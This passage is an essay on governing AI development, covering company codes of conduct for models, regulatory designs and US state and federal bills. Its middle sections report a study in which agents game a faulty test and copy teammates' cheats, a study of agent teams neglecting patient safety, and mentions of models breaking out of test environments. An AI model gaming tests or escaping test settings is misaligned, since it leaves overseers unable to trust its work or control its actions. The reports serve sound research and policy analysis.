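If agents do more of the development work, they will have to follow some of the norms that human developers have followed. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, argue that models already follow a kind of professional ethics, learned from their training texts. Professional ethics can conflict with general ethics. For instance, a lawyer takes the client's side in a way that would be unfair in a judge or a neighbour. Members of a profession also disagree about its ethics, whether in law, medicine or programming. A company that wants its model to act professionally therefore has to decide whose version of a profession's ethics to teach it.

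OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. It has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant professional norms. OpenAI sets the outer limits, application developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the developers' limits.

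*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new section on oversight. Models should support attempts to correct them or shut them down, flag any sign that oversight has failed, and say when they disagree with a decision. They may not get around a prohibition by delegating the task. They must also treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test, which matters because several companies' models have broken out of test environments. If a person seems to be making a mistake, the model should point it out and then let the person decide.

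Mowshowitz contrasts these rules of action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, and then to adjust for the ways an AI's situation differs. Such a professional does careful work even if nobody will check it, admits mistakes, and objects through legitimate channels. To address the worry about coups, Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, seize power illegitimately, because people who did so in the past usually needed help from many others.

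Anthropic departs from the professional standard on whistleblowing. A conscientious engineer might report serious misconduct to an outside authority, as the ACM code allows. Anthropic asks Claude to more or less rule this out for now unless somebody has authorised it, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and a mistake could do serious harm. This is sensible while models can misread a situation, but it means a company could replace an engineer who might report misconduct with an agent that won't do so without authorisation.

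Microsoft published a draft Humanist Code of Conduct for its models in September 2026. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Its overriding aim is to keep people in meaningful control of AI, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. The code bars models from helping with biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out offensive hacking or trying to evade human oversight. Microsoft had not yet trained any models on the draft. It asked for public comments and planned to publish a revised version around the end of the year, to guide its models from 2027.

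Suppose a coding agent is in the position of the invented engineer who had run 250 of her 400 fraud tests, and a manager tells it to launch the product on Monday without the other 150 and record that all 400 are complete. GPT and Claude should both refuse to write the false record, because OpenAI and Anthropic require honesty. Both should also warn the manager about launching early, but they would then probably leave the decision to the manager, since the danger is a few fraudulent payments and not a catastrophe. The prohibitions that Woollacott lists from Microsoft's draft don't seem to cover the case. None of the three companies gives its models the power to hold up the launch until the tests are finished, which a licence would give the engineer.

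A model may also fail to follow its code of conduct. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### One company's code for its whole workforce

Putting norms into models has advantages. An agent has no salary or visa to lose by objecting. In McNamara's experiment, reading the ACM code of ethics made no measurable difference to engineers' decisions, but a company can train a model on its own code of conduct until the model's behaviour changes. Anyone can read the published codes and test whether the models follow them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wrote its Spec partly because it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape".

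When copies of one AI model replace human engineers, the main loss is independent judgement. Suppose a design has a subtle flaw, and each of twenty engineers has a 10% chance of noticing it. If they judge independently, there is about an 88% chance that at least one notices. Twenty copies of one model share the same training, so if the first copy misses the flaw, the others probably will too. In the extreme case where they all judge alike, the chance stays at 10%. Shared judgement can also help. If a manager looks for one lax engineer to approve an unsafe launch, every copy will refuse, provided the company taught the model the right rule.

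The company can also change the rule whenever it likes. When Google dropped its promise about weapons, it still employed people who believed in the promise and later objected to the Pentagon deal. A company that revises its model's norms can retrain the model, leaving no agents with the old ones to object. For example, OpenAI didn't need anyone's agreement for its October revision, which demoted the rule about controlling side effects so that users can now override it. Mowshowitz regretted this, although a Claude model he consulted predicted that it would make little practical difference.

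Professional bodies also revise their codes, but their members work for many employers, and no employer can rewrite the code alone. Microsoft's consultation lets outsiders comment, but Microsoft decides what to do with their comments. All three documents are self-regulation by a company. They would be closer to professional norms if the companies agreed on a common core that none could change alone.

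### How cheating spreads between agents

A code of conduct that works for one agent may not work for many. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether they learn to cheat from one another. Most used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run tests on its code. One test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the problem. A cheating agent might write code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

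When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Most of the increase seems to have come from one sentence telling agents that code that passed the tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated when their instructions included that sentence.

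Once the record showed that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The written rule had not changed, but, much like a human code that nobody enforces, it did little to prevent cheating when the system rewarded it.

Catching cheats helped, but many later agents still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer checked every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw these cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 agents still cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

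Warnings from honest agents worked better, if they came in time. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated when it did.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, and no submission was marked as accepted. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always take hold.

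Vaid interprets acceptance as a sign of what the group tolerates. Unusually, every task contained a test that only a cheat could pass, so agents may also have copied cheats because the record showed them how to pass that test. Both effects probably contributed, since many agents copied even rejected cheats, but they copied the identical cheat more often when the record marked it as accepted.

Training may matter a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

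### When safety is nobody's job

Agents can also neglect safety without breaking any rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. The study tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement per model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, which at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, over the $100,000 limit.

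Teams mostly made worse choices than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A company therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

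Srinivasan and colleagues blame *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program or to fix a danger when they found one. On the sepsis task, these differences accounted for about 84% of the single agent's advantage. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

The researchers then tried various ways of organising the team. The table gives their estimates for the sepsis task, across all five models.

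| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24.1 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26.4 |
| Team with both a specification and a lead | 31.8 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the safety of the whole program, and could change any part of it. Having a lead alone worked better with some models than with others, and combining the lead with the specification was the most reliable arrangement. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, which is roughly what an oath tells people. Combining a lead with the specification looks more like Sharma's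 rule that whoever approves the final design must answer for all of it.

The study's benchmark for good behaviour was whatever a single Claude agent chose, and other companies' models may respond differently. A safety lead can stop a team's agents from overlooking a danger that the company wants them to catch. But the company that sets up the team also appoints the lead and writes its instructions, so the lead offers little protection if the company has decided to take the risk.

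## Central authority and mixed arrangements

When a company has decided to release a risky AI system, only somebody outside the company can stop it. Some people would give that power to a central body with authority over every developer. Others would spread it among many organisations, or have governments supervise private inspectors.

### Why a central body

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, the law professor Simon Chesterman (2021) doubts that AI developers could repeat the biologists' pause of 1974. He points out that nearly all of those biologists worked at public institutions, and that a single meeting could bring most of the leading ones together. AI developers are more numerous and more varied, so he expects only some of them to follow voluntary norms.

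Chesterman would let industry write most technical standards, but he wants governments to agree on a few global red lines. The obvious candidates are AI weapons and AI that nobody can contain. Another rule might require every AI system to be traceable to somebody with a presence in at least one country. He imagines an International Artificial Intelligence Agency to enforce these limits, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects them to check that they aren't building bombs.

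A body with legal powers could do things that no profession can. It could punish a developer that never signed a pledge, which would change the incentives for racing companies. Its inspectors could enter a data centre without the owner's consent. It could also stop every developer at once, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did in March 2019 when it grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in the country after two had crashed abroad.

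People who want an international halt rely on these powers most. They argue that if a superintelligent AI could kill everyone, a single developer who carries on could cause that, so an agreement that binds only willing developers is nearly worthless. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Controlling chips is sensible because few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so the draft also bans some research,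 which is much harder to detect.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared central and fragmented systems in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, summarises the trade-offs they found. A central institution has more political influence, costs less than several separate ones, and can make participation simpler, since a small country only has to send delegates to one place. Fragmented institutions can adapt to local needs and are less likely to fail all at once. Cihon and colleagues thought that a well-designed central body could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

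### What could go wrong with one authority

When there is only one regulator, companies have only one body to influence. *Regulatory capture* happens when regulators come to identify with the industry they oversee, often because they depend on it for information and future jobs. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) reports that the FAA's oversight was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes, and that government inspectors had repeatedly warned about this. The FAA also grounded the aircraft later than other regulators did, two days after China's.

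Passengers benefited from having more than one regulator, and so did patients in the case of thalidomide. Doctors in West Germany and Britain were already prescribing the drug when Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it in 1960 because she thought the evidence of its safety was weak. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, few of them American. If one world regulator had approved the drug, no other regulator could have refused it.

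This argument is weaker for frontier AI. Kelsey's refusal protected Americans because a drug mostly harms people in countries that allow it. If five governments forbid an open-weight model and a sixth allows it, people in all six can download it. Adding regulators then makes it more likely that one of them will wrongly allow a dangerous model, which is the unilateralist's curse again. Second opinions are therefore more useful for local harms, such as those from a biased lending model, than for the catastrophes that make people want a central body.

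A single rulebook also makes it harder to learn which rules work, because there is no other rulebook to compare it with. And a body that could forbid everyone else to train frontier models could let a favoured government train them, so the risk of an AI-enabled coup would depend partly on who controlled that body.

Governments may not agree to create a central authority. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international organisation with exclusive control of atomic power, but the Soviet Union refused. The weaker International Atomic Energy Agency was founded eleven years later. Its inspectors discovered in 1992 that North Korea had understated how much plutonium it had made, but the agency couldn't stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006. Chesterman thinks international law is weak because stricter rules would attract fewer countries.

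### Ostrom's eight principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had managed without a central authority, sometimes for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Anyone can check compliance by counting cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money. Farmers around Valencia in Spain settle irrigation disputes at a weekly court outside the cathedral.

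Ostrom found eight principles that such lasting arrangements had in common. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for the principles, though mostly from forests, fisheries and similar resources. In frontier AI, the shared resource would be something like public safety, which each company uses up a little when it takes a risk.

| Principle | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Met? |
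| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Six companies have signed the White House accord, but many others can train or modify capable models | No |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in line with benefits | Each company designs controls for its own systems, but a company that holds back bears the cost alone | Partly |
| Users can help change the rules | The six companies have agreed to meet to update their standards, but most staff have no say | Partly |
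| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Each company is due to hire its own auditor, who need not tell the other signatories anything | Partly |
| Penalties that start small and increase | States can fine some breaches, but the signatories cannot punish one another | Partly |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Companies can sue or complain in public | No |
| Governments let users organise themselves | The White House encourages the accord, but antitrust law may forbid an agreement to slow down | Partly |
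| Small organisations nested within larger ones | Companies, states and the EU all make rules, with little to connect them | Partly |

None of the eight conditions is fully met. The most serious problem is probably the lack of a clear boundary around who can develop AI, because developers who restrain themselves gain little if outsiders can build the same systems. Governments could help to set a boundary by controlling who gets large numbers of chips, but the developers' self-government would then depend on a state to enforce it.

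AI also differs from a pasture in ways that Ostrom's principles don't address. Overgrazing is visible and grass grows back, but harm from AI may be hard to detect or reverse. Small first penalties make sense when a first offence does little harm, so they would suit a company that skipped a test but not one that released a model capable of helping someone start a pandemic.

Human expertise may be a second shared resource. In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, Lovett (2026) argues that people can check an AI's work only if they know the subject deeply, which they usually learn in junior jobs. A company that replaces its juniors with AI keeps all the savings and can still hire experts whom others trained. Lovett predicts that if every company does this, there will eventually be few experts to hire, and says the monitoring and penalties that Ostrom recommended are largely missing in the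 professions most at risk. A central regulator would face the same shortage, because it would recruit its inspectors from the same people.

### Resilience and institutional reform

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the debate over who controls AI developers leaves out most of society. They disagree with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They place many AI executives in this group, and also some of the industry's fiercest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. They also disagree with people who treat existing institutions as fixed and use regulation or professional norms to keep AI out, for example by banning AI legal advice. This is a fair warning about professional norms, which can protect a profession's income as easily as they protect the public.

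They want to reform institutions instead. If AI finds promising drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, they would ask how to make the trials faster without making them less reliable. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want a range of defences and consider resilience the most neglected. Resilience means that society can withstand an attack or accident even when somebody has a dangerous model, for example by patching software quickly.

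Resilience works even against developers who never agreed to anything, which is a great advantage, but it can be slow. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to software maintainers by November still had no known fix. Preparing hospitals for an engineered pandemic would take much longer than writing a patch.

The case for relying on resilience is also stronger if AI improves gradually. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier agents, which they take as a sign that AI can't yet do open-ended research. This is useful evidence, but it may become outdated, because OpenAI's agents have improved quickly at shorter research tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models.

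### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and lawyer, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose dividing the work of regulating AI between governments and private companies. They think governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry bodies have this knowledge but no right to decide how much risk the public should accept. In a *regulatory market*, a government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them.

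Take the AI agent from the earlier example, which answers email for small businesses and pays their bills. The scheme might work like this, with invented numbers:

1. The government decides that such agents may fall for no more than one attempted fraud in 1,000.
2. A private regulator applies for a licence and shows that its methods can keep agents within that limit.
3. The agent's developer must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. Their contract lets the regulator inspect the developer and fine it.
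4. The regulator does the inspections. It might write ordinary rules, or build software that checks a sample of the agent's payments every day.
5. The government tests the results by sending 20,000 fake scams to agents that this regulator oversees. The limit allows 20 payments, but the agents make 60.
6. The government attaches conditions to the regulator's licence or suspends it. If the results don't improve, it revokes the licence and the developers have to find another regulator.

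Private regulators would compete on cost and convenience but, in theory, not on leniency, because all would have to meet the same target. A government could oversee five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. A regulator could also work in many countries, each of which would set its own targets and decide whether to license it.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a regulator that wants a company's business may help it cheat. Credit rating agencies, which were private and had no formal government oversight, failed badly before the 2008 financial crisis. Competing regulators also need enough companies to support them, and the small number of companies at the frontier makes this a serious problem. If three regulators evenly split the six companies that signed the White House accord, each would have two clients, and losing one could halve its income.

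Catastrophes are also hard to measure as an outcome. A government can count car crashes, but it would need about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe to be 95% sure that the yearly chance of one was below one in 1,000 per model (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%). It would have to rely on substitutes, such as how often models escape from test environments, and companies might learn to improve those figures without becoming safer.

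Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities similarly approve "notified bodies", many of them private, to check certain high-risk systems, and can withdraw that approval. But these bodies apply requirements set by the Act and official standards, so they have less freedom to invent methods than Hadfield and Clark want. Any such body depends on the state for much of its power, as did the nuclear operators' institute, which had a federal regulator behind it.

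### The state laws

In the United States, states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects some whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

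Illinois followed with its own act in July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes it as part of a push for a national framework led by states, since Congress had not passed one. Legislators modelled the act on the California and New York bills. It also requires yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Advocates of many centres hope for this kind of learning, in which one state can copy another's law and add to it.

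The California and New York laws mostly turn self-regulation into a legal duty. A company writes its own framework, and the state can punish it for not following that framework. This is better than the White House accord, which has no penalties, but it still lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

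On 3 September 2026, five legislators behind the three state laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). It called on all frontier companies to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify, which the state laws don't require. The legislators wrote that coordinated efforts to slow development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They did not want the framework to replace legislation, but it is striking that legislators sought a voluntary agreement at all. Their request gives the companies no protection from federal antitrust law.

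### Bills in Congress

Congress spent much of 2026 arguing about whether a federal law should override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would have overridden them for three years. A safety group said the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators later drafted a bill that would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and also overridden state laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

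The summer's incidents increased the pressure for a law. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, from opposite parties, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. On 16 September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus, and President Trump still opposed regulation. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported that there was almost no chance left to act before the November elections.

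*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have dangerous models evaluated and blocked. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external use |
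| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

MONITOR and FRONTIER are fairly close to Hadfield and Clark's idea, because private organisations would do the checking under a public regulator. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a central body. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders.

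The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt development, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If the act became law in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and only one of its sponsors is a Republican. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Londoño, who favours light regulation, sees a chance to pass a modest law in these conditions. A law that let the government block models would need either many more Republican votes or a change of mind by the president.

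### What each side concedes

Supporters of central authority acknowledge that it has limits. Chesterman thinks comprehensive global regulation of AI is unrealistic and probably undesirable, and expects industry's best practices to keep changing faster than laws. Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for the halt they propose and that new training methods could undermine it. Even the coalition that told senators not to trust companies to set the rules called the companies' recent voluntary commitments on transparency "a step forward", according to ARI.

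Ostrom never argued that communities could ignore the state. Two of her eight principles concern their relations with larger authorities, and she warned against treating any one arrangement as a cure for every problem. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and they take the possibility of AI automating its own research seriously enough to study how to detect it early.

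Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets as a supplement to other methods and do not expect them to work everywhere. They also accept that private regulators will be only as good as the government that supervises them. A government unwilling to regulate AI companies directly may be just as unwilling to revoke a private regulator's licence.
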